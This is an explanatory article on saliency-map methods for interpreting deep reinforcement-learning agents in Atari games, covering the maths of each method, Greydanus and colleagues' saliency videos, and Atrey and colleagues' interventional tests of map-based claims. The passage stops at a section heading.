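# Saliency maps for deep reinforcement-learning agents, and what they leave unexplained

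## How a deep reinforcement-learning agent chooses, and how a saliency map is computed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. It repeats this, often millions of times. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action. The network takes in the observation as a long list of numbers and outputs a score for each possible action. Such agents play video games and board games and control robots. Nobody writes down the rules by which they choose actions; any rules are in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

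A saliency map, one of the most common tools for trying to look inside a network, colours the parts of an input that most affect a chosen output. Researchers first made these maps for programs that label photographs, then applied them to agents. The results are appealing. When a map highlights the ball and the paddle in a game, a viewer concludes that the agent is watching the ball and moves the paddle because of it. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual practice as a few isolated frames from a trained agent, followed by a human interpretation of its strategy. Whether that interpretation holds depends a good deal on what quantity the colours represent, which differs between methods.

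### From one frame to one action

Most of the early work used games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a single network design on seven of these games from the screen image alone. The game emulator produces pictures of 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. A short program converts each picture to grey, shrinks it to 110 by 84 and crops it to an 84 by 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. It then stacks the last four squares. A single image shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. The stack makes movement visible to the network, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. The input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values.

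*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists the layers of the network that became standard soon afterwards. The first layer slides 32 filters across the input in steps of four pixels. Each filter has an 8-by-8 grid of weights for each of the four frames. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. This last operation is called ReLU, and it causes problems for saliency maps later on. The result is 32 grids of 20 by 20 numbers, each recording where one small pattern occurs. A second layer of 64 filters reduces this to grids of 9 by 9, and a third, also of 64, to 7 by 7. Each cell in these final grids depends on a patch of screen 36 pixels wide. The network feeds all 64 × 7 × 7 = 3,136 numbers into a layer of 512 units, which feeds an output layer with one number per action.

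Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), works through an example in which the game has six actions. The network outputs one number for each action, and the program takes the action with the largest number, except when it occasionally moves at random to explore. A network of this size has about 1.7 million weights.

### What the output numbers mean

The six numbers are Q-values. To define them one needs the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

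R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

One also needs the policy, π: the rule that turns an observation into probabilities over actions. For a Q-network the rule is simply to take the largest output. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the three quantities that matter here, for a state s and an action a:

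- the Q-value, Q(s, a): the expected return from taking a in s and following the policy from then on;
- the value, V(s): the average of the Q-values in s, weighted by the policy's probabilities;
- the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better a is than the agent's average prospect in s.

Suppose that moving left has a Q-value of 10, moving right has 8, and the policy picks each half the time. The value of the state is then 9, and the advantages are +1 and −1. So 9 of the 10 comes from the situation and only 1 from going left. In real agents, the differences between actions can be far smaller relative to the state's value. On Seaquest, a submarine game, Wang and colleagues cite an average gap of roughly 0.04 between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, in states whose average value was about 15. An input could change such a Q-value a lot without affecting which action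 the agent chooses.

Other agents produce the policy directly. The ones that Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied have n + 1 outputs for a game with n actions. The first n are raw action scores, h, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(hₐ) / Σ_b exp(h_b)

This part is the actor. The one remaining output is the critic, which estimates V(s). The agent doesn't use this estimate to choose actions during play. The estimate is used in training, to judge whether actions turned out better or worse than expected. The actor and critic share nearly all of the network. These agents also carry a memory from frame to frame, so their choices depend on more than the current picture.

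### Training scores outcomes

A Q-network learns by comparing its estimate with what happened next. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. The training program then forms a target,

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the next actions a′,

and nudges the weights so as to shrink the squared error (y − Q(s, a))². Mnih and colleagues did this over ten million frames per game. Their network had the screen, the reward, a signal for the end of the game and the list of possible actions to go on, and nothing else.

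That error has no term for the ball. If two networks arrive at the same Q-values by different routes, their error is the same, so training does not favour the route that a person would recognise. For example, Wang and colleagues note that Atari games are deterministic, so an agent that always starts from the same position could score well by memorising a sequence of moves. They therefore ran a second evaluation from 100 starting points taken from a human expert's play. This guards against memorisation, but it does not show which parts of the screen the agent relies on.

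Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward in training with +1 and every negative one with −1, which makes learning steadier across games. As they acknowledge, this also prevents the agent from distinguishing big rewards from small ones. The agent therefore learned to maximise a count of scoring events rather than the on-screen score that a spectator would assume it was maximising.

### Maps from gradients

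Every saliency method starts with a choice of output: a Q-value, an action score from the actor, or the critic's value. It then gives each input feature a score for that output, an attribution. The simplest way to get one is the plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced for image classifiers. They reason from the linear case. If a score is S(I) = w·I + b, a weighted sum of the pixels in image I, then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

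w = ∂S/∂I at I₀, and the map is M = |w|, pixel by pixel.

One backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives. The map is brightest at the pixels where a small change would move the score most, so even a stretch of empty road can be bright. Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores rather than probabilities when they generated images to represent a class, because a probability can also rise when the rival scores fall. The same ambiguity arises with an actor's softmax.

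Wang and colleagues were the first to apply this method to a game agent. Their network has separate branches for value and advantage, and they drew a map for each, using the absolute gradient of V and the absolute gradient of A for the best action. On Enduro, a racing game, the value map was bright along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score display. The advantage map was nearly blank when the road ahead was clear and lit up when a car was immediately in front. They took this to mean that the choice of action matters only when a collision threatens. That interpretation is sensible, but it rests on two frames, and nobody removed a car to see whether the steering changed. The two maps do show that one agent has more than one saliency map for the same frame. Taking the absolute value removes the gradient's sign, so the value map doesn't show whether a higher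 score would raise or lower the value estimate.

The plain gradient has a well-known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that got the output to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, to the actual input x:

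IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients brightens the image in steps from black to the actual frame and measures how sensitive the output F is to pixel i at each step. The pixel's attribution is the average of these sensitivities multiplied by the pixel's total change in value. In practice, 20 to 300 steps are enough. The attributions of all the pixels add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), where x is the frame and x′ is the black image. This property is called completeness. For a critic, the map therefore divides the difference between the value of the frame and the value of a black one among the pixels.

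The saliency map therefore depends on the choice of baseline. If a pixel has the same brightness in the frame as in the baseline, the first factor in the formula is 0, so the pixel scores exactly 0 however the network uses it. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, a hole in the wall is black. With a black baseline, the hole always scores 0, even if the agent aims for it.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, goes backwards too, but it hands down shares of the output instead of derivatives. The chosen output is the starting amount of "relevance". Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the units below in proportion to what they contributed, until the whole amount reaches the pixels:

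Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j.

If a unit has relevance 5, inputs 3 and 1, and weights 1 and 2, the inputs contribute 3 and 2 and receive those amounts of relevance. This is one of several rules. For the bottom layers of Atari agents, Lapuschkin and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), list a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which gives 1 and 4 here, and a flat rule that gives 2.5 and 2.5. All three rules conserve the total. With the flat rule, the finest detail of the picture comes from the rule itself. Beylier and colleagues prefer LRP because it produces sharp maps and takes little computation, while Sundararajan and colleagues object that it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

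Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. It works on the grids of the last convolutional layer, the 7-by-7 ones in the standard Atari network. Weitkamp and colleagues, in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), adapted it to an actor by using the score hₐ of one action before the softmax. For each grid Lᵏ with Z cells they average the gradient over the cells and then use the averages as weights:

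αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂hₐ/∂Lᵏᵢⱼ, and the map is g(Σₖ αₖLᵏ).

In the original method, g is a ReLU, which sets every region that counts against the action to zero. Weitkamp and colleagues used a gentler function. The same method works for the critic. In the standard network, the map has 49 cells. When the map is stretched over the screen, each cell covers 12 by 12 pixels but depends on a patch three times as wide, so a bright region gives only a rough location.

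Saliency maps can give very different impressions of the same agent, depending on the output and method chosen. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) applied several of these techniques to one actor-critic agent for Breakout. The actor's plain gradients were so small that the map looked empty until the experimenters multiplied them by 250, while the critic's showed some activity around the ball. Grad-CAM highlighted the ball and paddle clearly for the critic, and for the actor it picked out both with the colours inverted.

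### Maps from taking something away

Perturbation methods need no derivatives. They change the input and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covered one portion of a photograph after another and recorded the effect on the classifier's output. For a patch p the attribution is

φ(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered).

The output f can again be a Q-value, an action score or the critic's value. Each position requires a full run of the network, and an 84-by-84 frame has 7,056 positions. Choosing what to cover the patch with is a bigger difficulty. Greydanus and colleagues object that a grey square adds a new colour and new edges as well as removing information, so they blur the patch instead. In a game made of a few flat shapes, a grey square may well look like another object. Most such scores measure any change in the output,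 but SARFA, a later method, is designed to isolate the effect on one chosen action.

Another way around the square is to remove whole objects. Iyer and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), detect the objects on the screen, paint over one at a time in the background colour, and compare Q-values:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

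A positive w marks a "good" object, whose presence raises the expected future reward, and a negative w marks a "bad" one. In Ms. Pac-Man, the object map shades individual ghosts and pellets, while a pixel map shows a vague cloud. The computation needed grows only with the number of objects. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a companion paper, presents the same method and judges the object map "more clear and meaningful". Both papers base that judgment on looking at the pictures, so it concerns how readable the maps are, not whether they describe the agent correctly.

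An object can also get a large score from its effect on a Q-value without affecting the agent's choice. Suppose that the two best actions have Q-values of 10 and 9, and that painting out a cherry lowers them to 7 and 6. The cherry scores +3, but the agent still chooses the same action. To explain the choice, one would have to measure the cherry's effect on the difference between the two Q-values, which is 0. The method also gives no score to anything the object detector can't recognize.

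### Attention built into the agent

All the methods so far work on a finished network. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, changed the agent instead, so that its visual information has to pass through a bottleneck. In soft attention of this general kind, the agent issues a query q, a list of numbers. Each location i in the processed image has a key kᵢ, which the network compares with the query, and a content vector vᵢ. The comparison sets the weights, and only the weighted sum travels on:

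aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ), output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The map is the set of weights aᵢ laid over the screen. In Mott and colleagues' agent, some queries concern position ("where") and others content ("what"). The agent's Atari scores were competitive with the best of the time. Nikulin and colleagues also built attention into Atari agents, in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019). When the actor and critic share a bottleneck, they also share a single map, so *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the policy and the state value separate attention maps.

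Mott and colleagues write that the attention output allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent". This is a stronger claim than a gradient map can support, and it is partly justified, because a location with zero weight contributes nothing through that channel. But the content vector at a location already mixes in information from its surroundings, as the 36-pixel patches above do, and a large weight shows that some information passed through, but not how later layers used it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), reports that in transformers, the networks behind language models, quite different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. The method also can't be used on an agent already trained without it.

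### One function, four answers

The function min(1, x1 + x2), with both inputs equal to 1, is small enough to check by hand and shows how these methods give different results. The inputs could be two cues that an enemy is close, its shape and its shadow, and the output a danger signal that is fully on when either cue is. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a tiny network of this form to show where gradients and the removal of single inputs fail.

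| Computed at x1 = x2 = 1 | Result | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 for x1, 0 for x2 | Would a slight change in this input move the output? |
| Remove one input | 0 for x1, 0 for x2 | Does the output need this input while the other stays? |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 for x1, 0.5 for x2 | What is this input's share of the rise from 0 to 1? |
| Remove both inputs | 1 for the pair | Does the output need the two together? |

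The gradient is 0 because x1 + x2 is 2, and the output is flat once the sum passes 1. Setting x1 to 0 gives min(1, 0 + 1), which is still 1. For integrated gradients, both inputs grow together from 0. The gradient with respect to each input is 1 until they reach 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each integral is 0.5. Shapley values, which come from game theory, also give each input 0.5 here. With a baseline of (1, 0) instead, the integrated-gradients shares are both 0 because the output doesn't change along that path.

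All four rows are faithful in the sense that they match what the function computes, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from the zeros that the function ignores its inputs, or from the 0.5 that deleting x1 would halve the output. The methods no longer conflict at x1 = x2 = 0.4, where each input has a gradient of 1, removing it lowers the output by 0.4, and its integrated-gradients share is 0.4. The methods give conflicting results when cues are redundant, and a game screen has many redundant cues, including shadows, trails and repeated patterns.

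### Effect, combination and aim

If a saliency method correctly measures what it is designed to measure, its map gives some information about which inputs affect the chosen output at that moment. People usually also want to know how the network combines those inputs and what the agent is pursuing over time, but neither can be inferred from the map alone.

A saliency map can fail to show how an agent combines its inputs. Sarpong and Commey compute integrated gradients for the product x1 · x2 at (1, 1) from the baseline (0, 0) and get 0.5 for each input, the same attributions that min(1, x1 + x2) receives. Yet if each input is either 0 or 1, the product is 1 only when both inputs are 1, while the minimum is 1 when at least one is. An agent that retreats when an enemy is near *and* its ammunition is out could have the same map as an agent that retreats when either is true. To tell them apart,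 one has to intervene, that is, change the input deliberately and see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. For example, one could refill the ammunition, leave the enemy where it is, and see whether the agent still retreats.

An agent's goal is even harder to read from a saliency map, because it is a fact about many situations. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers partly by what they try to explain: a single action, a sequence of interactions, or the policy as a whole. A saliency map of one frame explains at most a single action. For example, an agent might walk to a key, pick it up and open a door, with the map highlighting the key at every step of the approach. Training may have produced an agent that collects keys to get through doors, or one that collects keys wherever it finds them. If every level has one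 key and one door, both agents can take the same steps, and their maps can highlight the key in the same way. They would behave differently in a level with keys and no door.

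## Atari games: the first saliency videos and why they persuaded people

Wang and colleagues drew their maps for single frames of a racing game. Sam Greydanus, a visiting researcher at Oregon State University, wanted maps for whole games. Greydanus had trained three agents that played Atari games better than people do, but did not know what the agents had learned. In a blog post, Greydanus (2017) asked, "What is the agent looking at in order to make its decisions?" To answer this, Greydanus made videos of the games with coloured patches over the screen, blue for the actor and red for the critic. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues presented the work in a talk at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

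### Blurring one spot at a time

Each agent receives one grey frame of 80 by 80 pixels at a time, and a memory of 256 units carries information over from earlier frames. To score the point (i, j), the method blurs the frame around that point and runs the network again. The altered frame is

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the frame, A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. M is a mask that peaks at (i, j) and falls off in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so ten pixels away it is about a seventh of its peak. The result is the original frame with a blurred spot around (i, j). If that spot covers the ball in Pong, the blur spreads out the ball's pixels, and the network has less information about where the ball is.

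The score for the actor is half the squared change in its raw action scores h, also called logits:

S_π(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (hₐ − h′ₐ)², where h′ is computed from the altered frame.

The critic gets a separate map, S_V(i, j) = ½ (V − V′)². Greydanus and colleagues used the logits rather than the probabilities because they gave sharper maps. They computed a score only at every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result to fit the screen, so an 80-by-80 frame takes 256 runs of the network instead of 6,400.

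They first tried gradients, but found the results hard to interpret over a full game. They argue that a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning, such as a speckle of pixel adjustments that no game would display. The blur allows only one kind of change, which is local and easy to picture. The method still measures a slope, because h − h′ approximates the slope of the network's output in the direction of the blur. They hypothesize that restricting the direction in this way makes the maps easier to interpret. But a Pong screen never contains a smeared ball either, so their objection to gradients also applies to the blur, though less severely. Their printed comparison is a pair of pictures, which is evidence that the blur maps are more readable, but not that they are more faithful.

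As with the cherry in the object maps, a spot with high saliency need not affect the choice of action. The formula for the actor can even give such a spot a higher saliency than one that changes which action the agent prefers. Suppose an agent has three actions with scores 2, 1 and 0. Blurring one spot raises all three scores by 1, so the spot's saliency is ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, yet softmax turns 3, 2 and 1 into the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Blurring another spot swaps the first two scores, giving 1, 2 and 0. The agent now prefers a different action, but the saliency of this spot is only ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1.

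Open black space scores 0 because blurring it changes nothing. It also scores 0 under integrated gradients with a black baseline. Unlike integrated gradients, the blur method can give a hole in the Breakout wall a score above 0, because blurring spreads the neighbouring bricks into the hole.

### What they read from the videos

Greydanus and colleagues made videos of three 2,000-frame episodes and noted the strategies that stood out. The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" the opponent could not return. From ordinary footage, the researchers had thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. In the saliency video, almost nothing except the agent's own paddle was bright as the ball approached, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism by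 learning a precise series of actions that wins a point, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent. After the shot, the brightness centred on the ball, which they thought made sense because neither paddle could affect the outcome any more.

A dim ball has at least one other possible explanation, which is the agent's memory. The method blurs only the current frame and leaves the agent's memory of earlier frames alone. An agent that has followed the ball for twenty frames can work out roughly where it will be in the next one, so blurring the ball in that frame has little effect on it. The ball could therefore be dim for an agent that tracks it closely as well as for one that ignores it. In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, memory seemed to matter most to the Pong agent just before the ball reached the paddle, which gives this explanation some support.

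In Space Invaders, where a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at rows of aliens, the researchers had been unsure whether the agent sprayed shots at dense clusters or picked out individual targets. The videos persuaded them that it aimed. The actor's map highlighted a particular alien, then the ship fired, and then the critic's map highlighted the same alien, "in anticipation of an upcoming reward". They admit that the actor's highlighting is hard to see, because the critic's map is also bright around an alien that the ship has just destroyed. Both maps were also often bright above the ship. They suggest this may help the agent tell whether it has cover or a clear shot.

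The Breakout agent used a well-known strategy of sending the ball repeatedly at one part of the wall until it broke through, after which the ball bounced around above the bricks and scored quickly. The location of the future tunnel became salient suddenly, although Greydanus and colleagues had expected it to be salient from early in the game. In one example, the critic's map shows little saliency, but 20 frames later a bright patch appears at the far left of the wall and remains for the next 70 frames. They describe this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. But the patch belongs to the critic, which does not choose the moves. A critic that has learned that a nearly finished tunnel is worth a lot of points would produce the same patch whether or not the actor was aiming at the tunnel.

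Greydanus and colleagues also saved copies of the agents every ten million frames during training. The maps for untrained Breakout agents had bright patches nearly everywhere. Later in training, the actor's map concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the upper left corner of the wall. In the maps for half-trained Space Invaders agents, the shield in front of the ship was bright, and the researchers thought these agents were firing upwards without aiming. All the frames in this comparison come from games played by fully trained agents, so the early maps show how a less-trained network responds to positions it may rarely have reached in its own games.

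Greydanus and colleagues also used the maps to debug three other agents that played worse than people. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors they had already cleared of dots, as a stand-in for Ms. Pac-Man's own position, and the map highlighted neither her nor the ghosts. In Frostbite, where the player leaps between floating platforms, the map highlighted the final goal at the top of the screen rather than the next platform. In Enduro, it highlighted the distant mountains rather than the car ahead. The Ms. Pac-Man map led the researchers to re-examine the reward, and they noticed that the agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. They suggest that this was too little for the agent to learn that ghosts are bad, but they do not report training another agent with a penalty to test the idea.

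They tested none of these readings by changing the game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, list eight claims from the paper about Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, and record no experiment for any of them. When they tested the tunnel reading themselves, by shifting the bricks sideways, the bright patch did not simply move with the tunnel. Each of the main readings does make a prediction about play that an experimenter could check:

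| Reading | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Pong: the agent has memorised a winning series of moves | Change the ball's starting position or the opponent's movements, and see whether the kill shot still works |
| Space Invaders: the agent picks one alien and aims at it | Remove that alien before the shot, and see whether the ship still lines up with the same spot |
| Breakout: the agent switches to digging a tunnel | Move the weak part of the wall, and see whether the ball goes there |
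| Ms. Pac-Man: the agent ignores the ghosts | Add or remove a ghost on the agent's path, and compare its moves |

Without such tests, it is hard to show that an interpretation of a saliency map is wrong. In Pong, the ball was dim before the shot and bright after it. There was a sensible explanation for each, but there would probably have been one for the reverse pattern too. Beylier and colleagues call this risk "post-hoc storytelling".

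### Agents that cheat

In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues knew in advance what a good map should show. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, with one position for each action, and lit the position for the move that a strong "expert" agent rated best. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's moves. The "overfit" agents could do this from the hints alone. The control agents got random hint pixels, so they had to predict the moves from the ball, the paddle and the rest of the game.

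Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above the human level. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the overfit agents from the others by watching them play. They could tell them apart with the saliency maps in all three games, because the hint pixels were bright for the overfit agents.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the maps reflect something real about the network. A map that highlighted only moving objects and sharp edges would look much the same for both kinds of agent. In an earlier workshop version, Greydanus and colleagues say the example was partly meant to validate the method and call it "contrived", which it is. The agents learned by supervised imitation, with the expert's move as the correct answer for every frame, rather than by reinforcement. The result therefore applies to reward-trained agents only if the method works equally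 well on them. The experimenters had also planted the shortcut themselves, in a fixed place away from everything else on the screen, so they knew where to look, unlike someone inspecting an ordinary agent.

The hint pixels are also unusually easy to interpret. They contain only the expert's move, so if an agent depends on them, there is little doubt about what it uses them for. An alien in Space Invaders would be bright whether the agent used it as a target, a threat or a landmark. The success with the hint pixels therefore supports inferring that the network depends on a bright patch much more than it supports inferring from that dependence that the agent is aiming.

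Greydanus and colleagues don't report scrambling the hints during play, an easy test that should have ruined the overfit agents' scores if they relied on the hints. The training set-up makes that reliance very likely, but in some frames the saliency maps highlighted the ball for the overfit agents too. The test would have measured how well these agents could play without the hints.

### Thirty-one students

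Greydanus and colleagues used the same pair of agents to test whether the maps help people with no training in the field. They showed 31 students at Oregon State videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
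| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Of the 31 students, 11 chose the control agent without the maps and 18 chose it with them. Those who changed their minds generally explained that the overfit agent attended mainly to "the green dots", which were the hint pixels. The students also said what visual information they thought each agent primarily used. Without maps, 21 said that the overfit agent used the ball, while with maps, 21 said that it used the hint pixels.

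So the maps did help, but 13 of the 31 students still failed to pick the control agent. Every student also saw the videos in the same order, and no second group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the change could come from a second look. The task suited the maps, since a row of glowing dots outside the playing area looks obviously suspicious. Answers about the control agent, which used the game itself, became more scattered, and the share of students who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3%. Greydanus and colleagues think this is because the maps showed several objects to be important at once. That may be right, and it means the maps gave these students a less definite idea of the control agent than the plain video did.

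### Why the videos were convincing

Saliency videos were much easier to interpret than the other tools of the time. A t-SNE plot shows each internal state of the network as a dot and places similar states close together, so reading one requires some knowledge of what a network's internal state is. A reward curve shows that an agent is improving but not how. A saliency video is overlaid on a game the viewer can already follow, so someone who knows what a ball and a paddle are for can supply the rest of the explanation themselves.

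The patches also move with the play. When an alien that affects the network's output drifts sideways, its patch drifts with it, and the agent seems to be tracking the alien. But the method computes a fresh map for each frame, and any moving object that affects the output would give the same impression. The shape of the patches also makes the videos persuasive. Because the smudge is wide and the scores are five pixels apart, the maps show soft spots that look like a spotlight or a record of someone's gaze, whereas gradients tend to give scattered dots.

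Greydanus writes that the maps show where the agent "looks", and the paper describes agents as attending, tracking and monitoring. The comparison with a gaze is misleading in one important way. People see fine detail only near the point where their eyes are aimed, while the network receives all 6,400 pixels of every frame at full detail. A dark area on the map is one where blurring changed the output little. The network may still have used information from that area, and the blur may have had little effect because, for instance, the same information was available elsewhere.

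The videos were probably easier to trust because they surprised the people who made them. Greydanus and colleagues guessed each agent's strategy before watching the saliency videos, and Greydanus reports that all three agents turned out to be doing something different from what they had imagined. But the researchers replaced their guesses with new interpretations of the same kind, which needed just as much testing even though they were surprising.

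Saliency maps have remained popular. Saulières surveyed papers up to 2024, without claiming to be complete, and counted 54 works that explain an agent's action by the importance of its input features. Of these, 32 use saliency maps: 15 take them from attention built into the agent, 10 from perturbation and 7 from gradients. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a notebook for the explanation toolkit xaitk-saliency, is meant to reproduce the original Breakout results.

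Greydanus and colleagues wanted the maps to be one tool among several. They write at the end of the paper that researchers will need "not one, but many techniques" to work out how and why a policy acts as it does. One reason Greydanus gives in the blog post is that a map of the current frame leaves out the agents' memory.

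## Breakout and Amidar: testing what the maps seemed to show

Atrey and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed the literature to find out how often researchers check their interpretations of saliency maps. They then took three interpretations of the same kind and tested them by altering the games. They presented the results in 2020 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, and later papers on agents often cite these results when warning against trusting saliency maps.

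### Forty-six claims

They reviewed 90 papers that cited a saliency method and found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent, nearly always one that played Atari games. The 11 papers contain 46 claims, all of which treat a bright area as the thing the agent is focusing on. Forty of the claims (87%) also explain the agent's behaviour, mostly by inferring from the map and the agent's moves what the network might have learned. Researchers had gathered further evidence for only 3 of the 46 claims (7%).

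Those three checks were simple. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they put an extra pellet next to a familiar path, and the agent walked past it. They also suspected that their Space Invaders agent relied on shooting from the left. When they turned the triangle of aliens upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues thought a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They watched it play several games, and it died mainly of suffocation. The evidence supported the suspected weakness in all three cases, but nobody had checked any of the claims that credited an agent with a skill.

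The count partly reflects the habits of two groups, because 17 of the 46 claims come from one paper by Yang and colleagues and eight more come from Greydanus and colleagues. Atrey and colleagues also chose papers that used saliency maps to explain agents, so the 87% figure does not apply to all papers that contain such maps. Counting by paper gives a similar result, though, since only 2 of the 11 check any of their claims.

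Some of the claims would be hard to check. According to one, a Seaquest agent noticed a diver, "misunderstood" it as an enemy and shot at it. An experimenter could count how often the agent shoots at divers, but it is unclear what count would show that the agent had not misunderstood them.

### Editing the picture and editing the game

To work out what a proper test would need, Atrey and colleagues drew a diagram of the causes that lead from a game to an agent's move:

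game state → pixels → network outputs → action → next game state

The game state is the information the game program tracks, such as the position of the ball, the remaining bricks and the score. A drawing routine turns the state into pixels, which are all the network receives. Gradients, blurring and covering all work on the pixels, but a person who concludes that an agent "aims at tunnels" is making a claim about the bricks and gaps in the game state. Training also does not settle how the network should respond to pictures the drawing routine never produces, such as one with a blurred ball.

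They distinguish three kinds of change that an experimenter can make:

- A *distortion* changes the pixels but not the game state. Blurring a spot is a distortion, and so is the faint noise that an attacker adds to a photograph to fool an image classifier.
- A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game state, and therefore the pixels, but keeps the concept that the claim is about. If the experimenter mirrors the wall in Breakout, the tunnel moves to the other side but is still a tunnel.
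- A *fat-hand* intervention changes the concept as well, or something else that the experimenter meant to leave alone. Moving the player's character to a new position can do this. The name comes from the study of causation and suggests a hand too clumsy to press only one button.

Whether an edit preserves the relevant concept depends on the claim being tested. Mirroring only the wall preserves the concept "there is a tunnel" but not "the tunnel is above the paddle".

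A pixel edit changes the picture the agent receives but not the game itself. If an experimenter paints over an enemy, the enemy is missing from the network's input but remains in the game's memory and still kills the player on contact. An agent that behaves differently after this edit may be unable to detect a threat that still exists. Deleting the enemy from the game state removes both its image and the danger. The experimenter can then let the game run on and watch how the agent copes with a situation that is real within the game.

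The distinction matters less for a single frame, because a network without memory gives the same outputs for the same pixels, however they were produced. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that they could have made all their Breakout changes by editing the image.

Most researchers use an emulator that runs the original Atari programs, whose internal state is hard to find and alter. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *ToyBox*, therefore rewrote Atari games so that an experimenter can pause play, change the state and resume. Atrey and colleagues, whose group overlaps with this one, used the rewritten games for their tests. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, a fuller account of the system, observe that the enemies in the maze game Amidar move in fixed loops, which the original program probably stores as a table of positions. If so, moving an enemy has no lasting effect, because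 the enemy jumps to the next position in the table. The rewritten version also offers enemies whose moves depend on their current position.

Atrey and colleagues then propose a pattern for turning a reading into a claim that evidence could contradict:

X is salient → the agent has learned R → the agent does B

X is a set of things on the screen, R is something the network represents, and B is behaviour over many frames. For the tunnel, X is the bricks, R is the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The pattern is useful because the word "attends" doesn't distinguish these three things. A map shows only X, so an experimenter has to observe B by watching the game and infer R.

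They mainly test whether the saliency on X stays the same when they change the state but keep the concept. They reason that the trained network is fixed, so the relation between what it has learned and what is salient should be fixed too.

### Moving the tunnel

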